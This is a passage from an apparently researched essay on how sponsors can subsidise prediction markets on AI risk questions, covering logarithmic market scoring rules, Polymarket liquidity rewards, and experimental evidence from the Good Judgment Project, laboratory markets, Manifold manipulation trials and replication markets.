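The expected loss is much smaller. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that if the starting price is right, the sponsor expects to lose at most b times its *entropy*,

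H(p₀) = −p₀ ln p₀ − (1 − p₀) ln(1 − p₀).

The most a sponsor should expect to lose is 0.69b if its best estimate is 50% and the question opens there, 0.33b at 10% and 0.06b at 1%. Hanson therefore advises sponsors to open at their own best estimate. If a sponsor opens a rare-event question at 50% when everybody already thinks the chance is about 1%, it pays the first trader roughly 0.64b on average without learning anything.

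The same money can also buy forecasts of combinations of events. A single LMSR could cover both the speed of AI progress and whether an AI catastrophe happens, and at a given b its maximum expected cost would be no more than that of two separate markets. A bet on a catastrophe given rapid progress would not change the price of rapid progress. Hanson proves that with three or more outcomes only the logarithmic rule has this property. But updating the prices can become computationally infeasible when there are many variables.

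### What it costs to pay for research

If q is the true probability, a trader who moves the price from p to q earns on average

b × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The expression in brackets is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. It gives the smallest b that makes a piece of research worthwhile for someone who cares only about average winnings. Here is what it takes to cover research costing $5,000:

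| | Research moves 10% to 20% | Research moves 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| b needed | $113,000 | $1.28 million |
| Sponsor's maximum loss | $259,000 | $5.9 million |
| Sponsor's maximum expected loss, if the starting price is right | $37,000 | $72,000 |
| What the trader pays for shares | $13,300 | $13,000 |
| Trader's profit on the shares if the event happens | $78,000 | $886,000 |

Both findings double the probability, but paying for the second requires a b about eleven times as large and puts about 23 times as much of the sponsor's money at risk. For small probabilities, b has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/p. Paying someone $5,000 to discover that a 0.1% risk is really 0.2% requires a b of about $13 million, which exposes the sponsor to a possible loss of $89 million.

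This is a problem for questions about rare AI incidents, though the maximum loss overstates it. The sponsor pays $5.9 million only if the incident happens and traders were already certain that it would. If it happens while the price is at 2%, the sponsor pays $886,000. The average cost is far lower, and a large foundation could probably afford it. But traders have to trust that the sponsor can pay in full just after an AI disaster, so somebody must set the money aside. Running many incident markets wouldn't spread the risk very well, because several incidents could happen in the same bad year for AI safety.

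Researchers also don't know in advance what they will find. If research is equally likely to raise an estimate from 5% to 8% or lower it to 2%, then b must be about $495,000 and the sponsor can lose about $1.5 million.

Competition increases the subsidy needed. If two people do the same research, only the first to trade gets paid for it. Each then expects half as much, so b has to double before both will do the work. The scoring rule also guarantees honesty only for people who trade once. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) cites earlier work showing that strategic traders under a scoring rule may withhold what they know at first, or bluff.

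A subsidy works much better when people already have the information. Suppose b is $5,000 and an AI company's employee knows of something that raises the chance of an incident from 10% to 80%. Trading on it earns the employee $6,800 on average, and the sponsor can't lose more than $11,500. Large changes to the estimate pay far more than small ones, and the employee had no research costs. The formula leaves out the risk that the employee might be breaking a confidentiality agreement. A modest LMSR is therefore a reasonable way to collect what people already know, but a poor way to pay for small improvements to the estimate of a rare event.

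### Other shapes of subsidy

The logarithm in the LMSR causes part of the problem with rare events. The entropy formula is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, so the LMSR pays little to anyone correcting an extreme price. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) studies how different designs spread the subsidy over prices and time. It describes the market maker's loss as the payment informed traders receive for correcting the price.

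One alternative in their paper is the *constant product* market maker, which holds a stock of Yes and No shares and sets prices so that the product of the two quantities never changes. Its expected subsidy at 1% is about a fifth of its subsidy at 50%, compared with about a twelfth for the LMSR. From their formulas, a sponsor who pays $5,000 for a move from 1% to 2% could lose at most about $2.8 million, roughly half the LMSR's figure. But at 50%, the same constant product market would be less than a quarter as deep as the LMSR. More generally, *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) proves that, for a given maximum loss, no market maker can be more liquid than another at every price. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile for the sponsor of an AI incident question, since depth at 50% is of little use if the price may never get there.

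Moallemi and colleagues also show how to vary liquidity over time so that expected losses follow a chosen schedule. On a question that closes in 2030, the sponsor could use this to reserve some of the subsidy for traders who bring new information in 2029.

### Choosing b

A larger b pays informed traders more, but it doesn't always make prices more accurate. Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, split the gap between the true probability and the current price into three parts:

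1. **Sampling error.** The traders' information is incomplete, so even their combined view is somewhat wrong. Under fairly mild assumptions, this error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of traders.
2. **Market-maker bias.** Traders who dislike risk stop buying before the price reaches their combined view. The remaining gap is roughly proportional to b when b is small.
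3. **Convergence error.** At any given moment, traders may not have finished trading. With a small b, the price jumps about with each trade, and it takes many trades to settle. With a larger b, it settles in fewer.

The sponsor can't reduce sampling error much by changing b, and has to trade off the other two errors. In simulations with ten traders and five possible outcomes, a larger b gave lower error after few trades, and a smaller b did better as trades accumulated. Dudík and colleagues conclude that b should be proportional to the total cash traders are willing to spend.

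For a Yes/No market, their model implies a simple formula for where the price settles:

log odds of the price = (W × traders' average log odds + b × starting log odds) / (W + b).

Here W is the traders' total risk tolerance in dollars, and the average gives more weight to traders who tolerate more risk. Someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000 would just about accept a coin toss to win $10,000 or lose $5,000. The market maker affects the price in the same way as an extra trader with a risk tolerance of b who always believes the starting price is correct.

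With ten such traders, W is $100,000. If they all think a risk is 2% and the market starts at 1%, the price settles at 1.05% with the b of $1.28 million that pays for $5,000 of research. With a b of $11,000, it settles at about 1.9%, which is quite accurate, but then nobody can expect to earn more than about $43 by finding out that the risk is 2%.

A larger subsidy doesn't solve this problem. At 1%, almost all of the reward comes as a huge payment in an unlikely event, so someone who bets a few thousand dollars won't take full advantage of a very large subsidy. One person with a $10,000 risk tolerance would buy only about 7,000 shares from the large market maker, for about $70, and would expect to gain $70. The $5,000 in the earlier calculation is available only to someone willing to buy 899,000 shares and lose the whole $13,000 stake 98 times out of 100. In practice that means a trading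 firm or a rich individual. The subsidy replaces the money uninformed traders would lose, but the market still needs informed traders with a lot of capital.

The exact numbers depend on the model's assumption about attitudes to risk, and its traders already have their beliefs and don't have to spend resources forming them, but the tension doesn't depend on those details. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) raises a related practical objection that one number controls both the price's responsiveness and the operator's maximum loss, which makes it hard to set for many different user-created markets. An observer also can't easily work out afterwards whether b was too large. Hassoun (2026), in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*, models price movements in these markets as depending on both the market's design and its traders' tolerance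 for risk.

For timeline questions, the sponsor also has to choose between one market and several. Suppose a milestone might arrive in any of ten periods. A single LMSR over all ten keeps their probabilities summing to one and, if it starts with equal probabilities, can lose at most 2.3b. Ten separate Yes/No markets with the same bias have a worst-case loss of at least 3.5b. Dudík and colleagues find that the two designs need about the same number of trades to reach a given accuracy, within a factor of two, so the main reason to use a single market is that it is cheaper.

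### Paying people to post offers

Despite these advantages, the largest exchanges use order books. Zang and colleagues explain that someone who posts offers in an order book can choose prices that earn a profit, whereas whoever funds an LMSR has to accept whatever loss results. An exchange that wants deeper markets can pay people directly to post offers.

Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes a scheme that divides a daily pot in each market among traders in proportion to their scores. Once a minute, at a random moment, the exchange scores every offer in the order book that is large enough and close enough to the midpoint. If the maximum distance is 3 cents, an offer 1 cent from the midpoint scores 0.44 per share and an offer 2 cents away scores 0.11. Traders who offer only to buy or only to sell score less, and they score nothing if the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90.

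That last rule affects most AI incident questions. To earn anything on a question priced at 2 cents, a trader must offer to sell Yes shares at perhaps 3 cents, risking 97 cents to gain 3. Few people seem keen to do this. In a sample of 600 Polymarket markets, *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found that the typical bid–ask spread was about 4% of the price for contracts near 50 cents, but 13–18% for contracts below 10 cents. It attributes the difference more to market makers' lopsided risk than to gamblers' fondness for long shots.

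In 2025 a Polymarket trader proposed using these rewards for AI forecasting. Polymarket then had about 25 AI markets, most of them thin. It was spending about $17,000 a day on rewards overall, but only $5 a day on the market on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The trader suggested raising $55,000, enough to pay $30 a day on each of ten markets for six months, and perhaps starting at $100 a day to attract attention.

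The trader argued that the most profitable traders don't have time for thin markets. They won't investigate an odd-looking price if they can bet only a few dollars on it, but in a deep market it is worth finding out whether the price is wrong. The trader also expected AI markets to be fairly cheap to support, because people who post offers mostly fear sudden news, and the probability of an AI milestone a year away doesn't usually change much in a day. Since the exchange pays rewards daily, a sponsor could stop at any time.

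The trader disclosed that they were active on Polymarket and stood to gain from any money flowing into it. They offered to stay out of the sponsored markets or to contribute some of their own money. It's unclear whether anyone funded the proposal. By February 2026, though, Polymarket had introduced sponsored rewards, which TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* describes as extra payments from a sponsor on top of the exchange's own. Anyone who wants deeper AI markets there can now pay for them without a special arrangement.

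### Do quote rewards buy information?

Polymarket's formula does not depend on whether the price turns out to be right. Gemini's *Liquidity Rewards Program*, a similar scheme at another exchange, gives credit even for offers that nobody accepts. Sponsors of quote rewards pay for the offers themselves, whereas an LMSR sponsor pays traders to move the price towards the truth.

Some of the reward money can still reach informed traders. In the earlier example, a researcher who put the chance of an incident at 30% could expect to make only $18 from a thin order book. If rewards persuade a market maker to offer 5,000 shares at 16 cents, the researcher can expect to make $700. The market maker can expect to lose the same amount, about 23 days of rewards at $30 a day, and would leave if that happened every week. Over six months the proposal would have paid about $5,500 per market. Unless market makers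 also earned money from uninformed traders, they could not afford to lose more than that to informed ones. If nearly all of it went to informed traders, it would cover one $5,000 research project.

Market makers have good reasons to pass on as little of the subsidy as possible. Zang and colleagues examined 738,393 trades in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts and found that 91% of regular market makers' profit came from holding shares until the contract settled, rather than from buying and reselling them. They infer that these traders post offers outside the range in which news could move the price. Informed traders then find no offers worth accepting, and the market makers profit from people who overpay. In their model, informed traders move to an LMSR if one is available. Their data contain no LMSR, so this prediction is untested, and a five-minute bet on Bitcoin is very different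 from a question about AI. But the mechanism is plausible, and rewards work against it by paying only for offers near the midpoint.

The trader's point about slow-moving prices therefore counts both for and against a subsidy. If news about AI rarely arrives, market makers will accept a small reward, but they will also rarely lose money to informed traders, so they will keep most of the reward.

An accident in February 2026 gave an extreme example of a sponsor buying trading activity without buying knowledge. *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) reported that a user mistakenly put $70,000 of sponsored rewards into a market on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027, and trading volume surged. According to Telonex, the spread had already been close to the minimum, but few shares were on offer behind it. Probably none of the new traders had researched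 the question.

Better evidence would come from comparing forecast errors in similar markets with and without rewards. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) sets out how to do this. Researchers would need to separate reward schemes from formal market-maker contracts and automated trading, and account for exchanges introducing them at different times in different markets. Dalen's simulation of 320 markets produced narrower spreads without better Brier scores, but Dalen designed it so that liquidity could improve more than accuracy, and presents it only as a test of the method. Nobody seems to know yet whether quote rewards improve forecasts.

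### The case against subsidies

In Works in Progress, Whitaker and Mazlish accept that a subsidy could take the place of the savers and gamblers they think prediction markets lack. They doubt anyone will want to pay for it, and they give three reasons.

Market prices are usually public, and even a private price would leak, so anyone who finds a forecast useful can free ride and leave someone else to pay for it. This explains well why companies don't sponsor markets on questions that interest their whole industry. It applies less to governments and charitable foundations, which often pay for things that everyone can use. A foundation worried about AI accidents may even want others to see the forecast. Whitaker and Mazlish concede that governments might sensibly subsidise some markets, and mention the economist Scott Sumner's proposal for one on the size of the economy. They add that a government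 may prefer to keep some forecasts private, such as those about foreign affairs.

Exchanges have their own reason to subsidise markets, since they earn money from trading, but they won't necessarily subsidise the useful ones. In April 2026 Polymarket set aside more than $5 million for liquidity in sports and esports, about ninety times the six-month budget for AI in the 2025 proposal.

Whitaker and Mazlish think that subsidies are expensive because they have to pay a whole crowd, whereas a sponsor who hires forecasters pays only one group. Attracting large trading firms might take profits in the millions. Hanson replies that an LMSR costs the same however many people use it. That is true for the sponsor, but the traders have to divide the money. If ten traders each spend $5,000 on research, at least one of them will lose money unless the total is at least $50,000. So Hanson's reply works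 well when traders already have relevant information, but not when they have to do research to get it.

They also think the extra accuracy is often worthless, since few people would act differently on a 63% chance than on a 60% one. This is less convincing for disasters, where an increase from 1% to 2% doubles the expected harm and might well change what a regulator does. Unfortunately, an LMSR pays least efficiently for this kind of correction.

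Instead of subsidizing a market, governments can ask intelligence agencies and companies can hire consultants. Both can explain their reasoning and say how their forecasts would change under different policies. An LMSR over combinations of events can supply the conditional probabilities, but not the explanations. And if a sponsor knows which expert to ask, hiring them for $5,000 is much simpler than setting aside $259,000 so that they can win $5,000 on average.

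The subsidy makes more sense when the sponsor doesn't know whom to ask. Hanson designed the rule for that situation. Under it, people choose the questions they know about and lose money when they are wrong. Whitaker and Mazlish acknowledge that markets may occasionally bribe insiders to leak information. They treat this as a minor exception, but it could be the most valuable use of markets on AI incidents, because employees of the company that built a system are likely to be the first to learn that it has behaved dangerously.

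## Experiments: thin markets, small crowds and selected forecasters

Hanson's claim that a sponsor can replace losing traders has had one large randomised test, though only with play money. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament on geopolitics, economics and public health, with four seasons of about nine months each. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of people and ran several forecasting systems side by side. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) used the project's data to compare the systems and the people using them.

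### An order book against a market maker

In the third season, the project randomly assigned 664 people to an order book and 679 to an LMSR market, with the same 147 questions in each. Everyone started with $10,000 of play money, and a contract paid $100 or nothing. Traders in the order book could see the six best offers on each side and needed another trader to accept their own. Traders in the LMSR market traded with a program that always quoted a price. The organisers set its liquidity parameter at 250 for every question, so on a Yes/No question that opened at 50%, the program could lose at most about $17,300, less than two traders' combined starting balances.

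The researchers took each market's price at midnight every day, scored these prices once the question had resolved, and averaged the scores over the days. On the Brier scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the LMSR scored 0.211 and the order book 0.245. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.024) but modest. On a Yes/No question, it is about the difference between always giving the correct answer a probability of 67.5% and always giving it 65%.

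The LMSR had this advantage without attracting more trade. The median question had 74 traders in the LMSR and 80 in the order book, and each market received about 300 orders per question. Most of the gap came from questions with few traders. The order book did worst, relative to the LMSR, on questions with fewer than 100 traders, and the two markets scored about the same where many people traded. The researchers' estimates imply that the gap also shrank from about 0.043 when a question opened to 0.009 when it closed.

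Atanasov and colleagues suggest that traders hesitate to tie up money in a question that won't pay out for months. This leaves few offers in an order book, which puts off other traders. An LMSR is less vulnerable to this because traders can always trade with the program.

The evidence for where the gap arose is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The correlation between the number of traders and the LMSR's advantage was only 0.17, and people chose which questions to trade, so questions with few traders may have differed in other ways. When the researchers measured time in days left rather than as a fraction of the question's life, the gap stayed about constant. But Hanson designed the LMSR for markets with few traders and predicted this pattern.

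### Groups of three

Dozens of traders per question is a lot for a specialist subject. In *Prediction Markets* (2010), Healy, Linardi and colleagues tested groups of only three traders, all students at Caltech.

In the simple version, the experimenters secretly picked one of two coins, one that landed heads 20% of the time and one that did so 40% of the time. Each student privately saw two to four flips, and the group had to estimate the chance of heads. The complex version had three linked coins and eight possible outcomes, each with its own contract. Nobody in these groups was a gambler or a hedger, so private information was the only obvious reason to trade.

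Each group used two of four systems, for eight rounds apiece. Besides an order book and a market scoring rule like the LMSR, there was racetrack betting, where the winners split the pot, and an *iterated poll*. In the poll, the students announced probabilities, saw the average and revised their answers, over five rounds. The experimenters then paid everyone according to how accurate the final average was. Slides on an early version, *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008), give the average distance between each system's probabilities and the ones that follow from pooling everybody's flips:

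| | Two outcomes | Eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Racetrack betting | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

The students traded in the order book in all 64 rounds, with no subsidy and no outsiders to profit from. These conditions are about as close to those of the no-trade theorem as a laboratory can get, and the theorem's prediction failed. The students may have traded partly because they had come for a trading experiment, but the result is still evidence against the claim that nobody trades without uninformed traders. The results for racetrack betting fit the theorem better, since nobody placed a bet in 13 of 64 rounds.

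The order book did fine with two outcomes, but trading didn't make it accurate with eight, where it did worse than every other system. Healy and colleagues think the students couldn't pay attention to eight contracts at once, since 46% of trades were in the two most active contracts and 8% in the two least active. The chance of three tails was 24 in 75 whatever the students had seen, but the order book still priced that outcome less accurately than any other system did.

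The scoring rule spread attention more evenly, but one confused student could move the probabilities a long way, and the round sometimes ended with them still there. The poll averages out such mistakes. It also gives everyone the same interest in a good answer, so participants have less reason to bluff. The experimenters counted 14 cases of misleading behaviour in the order book and 3 in the poll.

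Each figure in the table comes from only four groups, and the differences in the two-outcome column could easily be chance. But the poll's advantage over the order book in the complex version is large, and it also appears in the published paper. The scoring rule and the poll needed a sponsor, who paid about 26 cents per student per round in the simple version and 35 cents in the complex one. The poll's advantage is some evidence that, if only three or four people understand an AI question, a sponsor should ask them for probabilities, show them the average and let them revise, rather than open a market.

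### Selecting the forecasters

At the end of each season, the Good Judgment Project invited the top 2% of forecasters to join a group, the original "superforecasters". Those who had submitted probabilities qualified by their Brier scores, and those who had traded qualified by their earnings. In the fourth season there were enough superforecasters to fill both a market and a poll, which ran alongside the same systems for ordinary forecasters. All four crowds forecast the same 136 questions. The market was an LMSR. In the poll, forecasters worked in teams and shared information but submitted their own probabilities. An algorithm then averaged these, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the average towards 0% or 100%.

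| Brier score (0 to 2) | Elite crowd | Ordinary crowd |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) |
| Team poll | 0.156 (139 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |

The elite crowds scored about 21% better overall than crowds more than three times their size. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between markets and polls could be (p = 0.13). An older comparison in the same project favoured polls more clearly. It randomly assigned people to a market, independent polls or team polls, and the team polls did best, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. But that market was an order book, and Atanasov and colleagues think this explains why it did worse.

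Even very small elite crowds did well. The researchers repeatedly drew two of the elite poll's ten teams, 24 to 28 people, and took a simple average of their forecasts. These samples scored 0.176 on average, and every one beat the ordinary crowd's 0.203. But the elite forecasters were unusually keen. On average, they answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each.

The elite crowds did better because they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Events that the ordinary crowds put at 70% happened about 70% of the time, but those crowds made too many forecasts near 50%.

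The elite market's prices were also too close to 50%. Applying the poll's correction, which turns a price of 80% into about 86%, improves the elite market's score from 0.173 to 0.161, almost as good as the poll's. This looks like the market-maker bias that Dudík and colleagues describe, and a smaller b might have fixed it.

### Did the elite market need uninformed traders?

Everyone in the elite market was a proven forecaster, yet the market had plenty of trading and more accurate prices than a market with three times as many ordinary people. This is good evidence that accurate prices don't require many unskilled traders, at least when a program is always available to trade with.

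But the project never ran an order book with only elite traders. The program took the other side of every trade, so the experiment can't show whether 122 good forecasters would have given each other enough liquidity without it.

The ordinary market is also a poor stand-in for a market where informed and uninformed people mix. The project had moved the best forecasters out, so this market consisted of newcomers and people who hadn't reached the top 2%. The experiment therefore compares good forecasters with weaker ones. The theory is about how gamblers affect good forecasters, so testing it would require comparing good forecasters alone with the same people plus a few hundred gamblers.

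Elite forecasters can also be uninformed traders on some questions. Somebody with an excellent record may know nothing about a particular election and bet on it anyway. The elite market probably had a good many such trades.

People didn't join the elite systems at random. Of the 107 forecasters already in the elite group, 85 chose the poll and 22 chose the market. Most of the elite market's members had qualified through trading. This may have helped the poll slightly, and it makes the comparison between the elite market and the elite poll less reliable than the randomised one between the order book and the LMSR.

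The biggest difference from a sponsored market on an exchange is how traders were rewarded. They couldn't cash in their play money. Anyone who made at least 25 forecasts received a $250 gift certificate, and returning forecasters got another $100, however well they did. They also competed for places on a leaderboard, promotion to the elite and invitations to workshops. If everyone in the elite market received both certificates, the certificates cost about $43,000, or $314 a question.

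That is far less than the subsidies needed to pay for $5,000 of research. But the $314 leaves out the cost of finding these people among thousands of others over three years, and nobody varied the payments or the size of the subsidy, so the experiment can't show how much research a dollar of real subsidy buys, or whether an LMSR paying real winnings would do better than the gift certificates. The median question lasted 82 days, and Atanasov and colleagues say that long-term trends and rare events remain untested.

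Selecting forecasters also requires a track record, and trading profits are a noisy one. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between ranks in consecutive seasons was 0.38 in polls but only 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can decide a season's earnings. This mattered less at the very top, where people who had qualified through markets did as well in the elite poll as those who had qualified through polls. The rankings relied on about a hundred resolved questions a season, and a sponsor interested only in AI milestones might not collect that many in a decade. The sponsor would probably have to select people on other subjects and hope that their skill carries over to AI.

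### Who would the elite win from?

Hanson replied to these results in *Elite-Only Financial Markets* on Overcoming Bias. He agrees that selection makes sense for a manager with about 1,300 forecasters, 150 questions and several years to work with. To test the idea in another setting, he imagines a stock market where contestants first trade with fake money and only the top 2% can then make speculative trades with real money.

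According to Hanson, successful speculators today earn most of their profits from less successful speculators, and less from hedgers. Without the less successful speculators, the elite would compete for much smaller profits, and prices would probably become less accurate. He makes an exception for subsidised markets, where the subsidy might come through an automated market maker.

Without a subsidy, a trader of average skill in an elite-only market would earn nothing from research, though they could expect to profit steadily in an open market. The Good Judgment Project's elite market avoided this problem because its traders weren't motivated by money and a program was set up to absorb losses from trading with them.

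Hanson also worries about how the elite would be chosen. Contestants could buy their way in through private deals in which friends agree to lose to them. If official decisions depended on the prices, interest groups would press the selectors to admit their allies and exclude others. He therefore recommends keeping public markets open to everyone, though he would be more willing to restrict entry in a market run for a private owner.

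This seems a serious concern for AI risk, since many of the people best qualified to forecast it work for AI companies or for organisations that campaign about them. Selecting forecasters on Brier scores alone leaves less room for favouritism, but the scores would come from questions that have already resolved, and somebody has to decide which of those are relevant.

A commenter on the post adds that an open market is how one finds the best 2% in the first place. Another notes that Mellers and Tetlock, two of the paper's four authors, founded a company that sells forecasts, so they have a financial interest in finding that elite forecasters are valuable. Because the data come from a large competition with fixed scoring rules, that interest is more a reason to want a replication than to doubt the numbers.

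### Adding people with no reason to trade

Bloomfield, O'Hara and Saar (2009), in *How Noise Trading Affects Markets*, deliberately added uninformed traders to a laboratory order book to study their effect on the market. An early draft, *The Limits of Noise Trading* (Bloomfield, O'Hara and Saar, 2005), describes the design. Eight groups of twelve people traded 24 securities per group, for 150 seconds per security. Each security paid 50 laboratory dollars plus two random numbers between −25 and 25.

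Every group had four informed people, two who knew one of the random numbers and two who knew the other. Another four, much like hedgers, had to buy or sell a set number of shares or pay a large penalty. The last four had no information and no need to trade, and could have kept their money by doing nothing.

The uninformed traders in the experiment traded anyway, mostly by betting against recent price movements, and they lost. Their trading made the market more liquid. It increased volume and depth, narrowed the bid–ask spread and reduced the temporary price movements that trades caused. It also made prices less accurate, because they adjusted more slowly to new information. Glosten and Milgrom's model predicts much the same.

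The experimenters also taxed every trade. The tax discouraged informed traders about as much as uninformed ones, so uninformed trading harmed accuracy as much as before. The same might happen if a platform raised fees to keep out gamblers.

Every group included the four uninformed traders, so the experiment compares markets where they were more and less active, not markets with and without them. The more important limitation is that the experimenters gave the informed traders their information for free. In Kyle's model, noise trading can improve accuracy by making research worthwhile, but it can't do that when nobody has to pay for the research. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that uninformed traders slow the adjustment of prices once people have information, but no evidence on whether their losses lead anyone to do research. Healy and colleagues' experiments have the same gap,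 since they simply showed the students the coin flips.

### Traders who want the wrong price

In Hanson and Oprea's theory, a manipulator is one more source of noise for informed traders to profit from. Hanson, Oprea and Porter had already tested the idea in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), where they paid some traders extra if the price ended up high. Those traders offered higher prices, but the others allowed for this by changing the prices at which they would accept a trade, and market prices were as accurate as in markets without manipulators.

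Later laboratory work makes this less reassuring. That experiment adapted a design by Plott and Sunder, two economists who reported in 1988 that such markets bring scattered information together. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports a largely failed attempt to repeat their key findings with many more observations. A modified design did bring the information together reliably, so laboratory markets can do this, but their success depends a lot on the details of the design. Deck and colleagues found that manipulators who had plenty of money and cared only about the price could ruin a market's forecasts and even mislead the people who relied on them.

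Manipulators can also do harm without moving the price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), some participants acted as managers, who could use market prices to make a decision. When there were manipulators in the market, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. Merely suspecting manipulation led them to worse decisions, even when there wasn't any. A regulator looking at a thin market on AI accidents would have good reason to suspect manipulation, because AI companies would have an obvious motive.

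### Random trades on Manifold

Laboratory markets last minutes, and traders who want to correct a bad price have little else to do. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a more realistic experiment on Manifold, where many of the questions were about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they chose 817 markets, each with at least ten traders. In each market, they randomly chose to buy Yes until the price rose 5 percentage points, buy No until it fell 5 points, or do nothing. They could spend at most 200 units of Manifold's play money on each purchase, worth $2 as a donation to charity.

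The two pushes opened a gap of 10 points between the average Yes-group market and the average No-group market. The gap would have closed if traders had corrected the pushes, but it was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days.

Markets with more traders corrected faster. In the half of markets with more traders, 33% of the push had disappeared after a week, against 17% in the other half. In the top quarter, which averaged 56 traders, it was 37%. Markets with more trading in the previous 24 hours also corrected faster. Where the same question was on Metaculus, 47% of the push disappeared, against 23% elsewhere, perhaps because traders could compare the price with another forecast. This difference isn't quite statistically significant. Traders weren't assigned to markets at random, so busy markets may have corrected faster for some other reason.

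Rasooly and Rozzi explain how fairly sensible traders could leave a mistake in place for two months. Suppose traders disagree about an event, dislike risk and have limited money. When a stranger pushes the price from 50% to 55%, everyone wants to hold more No or less Yes. But each share they trade adds to their risk, so they stop before the price is back where it was. In a simulation with eleven such traders, trading reverses only about 40% of the push. With more traders, the price recovers further. It recovers less if traders also take the price as a sign that others know something, and not at all if they trust it completely.

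A follow-up used markets in a currency that people could exchange for dollars. The researchers pushed 110 of them by 4 points each, spending $15.72 on average. The effects faded somewhat faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because these markets were more active, but were still there six days later. Manifold shut these markets down in February 2025, so there is no evidence over longer periods.

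This makes it hard to believe that uninformed trades are harmless in a thin market. A $2 trade can move the price, and the effect can last. If the original price was right, an error of 3.75 points, half the gap after a week, adds only 0.0014 to the expected Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. But the same error would raise a market's estimate of the chance of an AI accident from 10% to almost 14%, and a reader couldn't tell that an uninformed trade had caused the change.

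The researchers left out markets that resolved after 2025, which they thought might be easier to manipulate. Their $2 limit also excluded most markets close to 0% or 100%, where a 5-point push costs much more. So the experiment doesn't cover distant AI timelines or rare AI incidents very well, and it may understate how easily markets on distant timelines can be manipulated and overstate this for markets on rare incidents.

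Manifold also has markets where one person naturally knows far more than everybody else. *Crowds Believe in You* covers 6,150 markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The median market had nine other traders. Events happened 4.4 points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. Prices moved towards the right answer late, and 38% of that movement came from the person the market was about, compared with 9% from the question's creator in markets about outside events.

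The other traders had little information, and their trading on the first day made the prices too optimistic. Markets about what an AI company will do next could have the same problem, since outsiders may trade a lot and still add very little information until an employee joins in.

### Markets on whether findings replicate

The closest tested analogue to markets on specialist AI questions is betting on whether scientific findings replicate. Since about 2012, researchers have repeated many published experiments in psychology and economics, and organisers have asked other scientists in the field to bet on the results before they came in. Few people are qualified to judge whether an obscure psychology result is real, hardly anyone would bet on it for fun, and the answer takes months.

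*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four of these projects, which covered 103 findings. In each project, a few dozen to just over a hundred researchers traded, usually starting with $50 or $100 from the organisers. They traded with an LMSR market maker, so the sponsor also covered the market maker's losses. Giving a hundred traders $50 each costs $5,000, or $250 a question across twenty questions.

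The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly, counting a price above 50% as a prediction that the finding would replicate. The same people had given their probabilities in a survey before trading, and the survey averages were right 66% of the time, a difference of seven findings out of 103. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for survey averages. So the survey already contained most of the useful information, and the market added a little.

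Averaging matters a lot in both cases. The Scientist's *Gambling on Reproducibility* reports that in the first of these projects, which covered psychology, individual psychologists predicted no better than chance.

Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021) argues that 73% is less impressive than it sounds. It describes the markets as a small number of traders betting small amounts of money, and notes that only 37% of the significant results in the original psychology project replicated. It puts the rate for social psychology at about 25%, so someone who always bet on failure there would be right about 75% of the time without knowing anything about the individual studies.

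The objection is fair for social psychology but too strong for the four projects together. *Forecasting Replications with Prediction Markets and Surveys* (Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer, 2019) reports that between 39% and 62% of findings replicated, depending on the project. Giving the same answer for every finding in a project would therefore have been right at most 62% of the time. The markets beat that by a reasonable margin, and the surveys only just did. Still, the pooled data show that the strength of the original statistical evidence also predicts replication, so part of what traders knew was available to anyone who read the published papers.

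In a later project, 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 online experiments would replicate, knowing that the organisers would repeat the 12 with the highest final prices and the 12 with the lowest. Ten of the top 12 replicated (83%), compared with four of the bottom 12 (33%). The samples are small, but a funder choosing which results to rely on would find the prices useful.

These projects are good evidence that a small group of specialists will trade on dull questions, without gamblers, if a sponsor supplies both the stakes and the market maker. They also suggest the sponsor can get most of the benefit from a survey. They are weak evidence about paying for research, because the traders could form a view by reading a paper they might have read anyway. The questions also had roughly even odds, which the LMSR handles far better than a 1% chance of an AI accident.

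## Trading records: who makes large markets accurate and who pays

In the experiments and the replication markets, a sponsor recruited the traders and covered their stakes. A commercial exchange has to attract its own customers, and in 2024 Whitaker and Mazlish argued in Works in Progress that prediction markets would never attract many. They divided the people who use financial markets into three groups and gave a reason why each would stay away.

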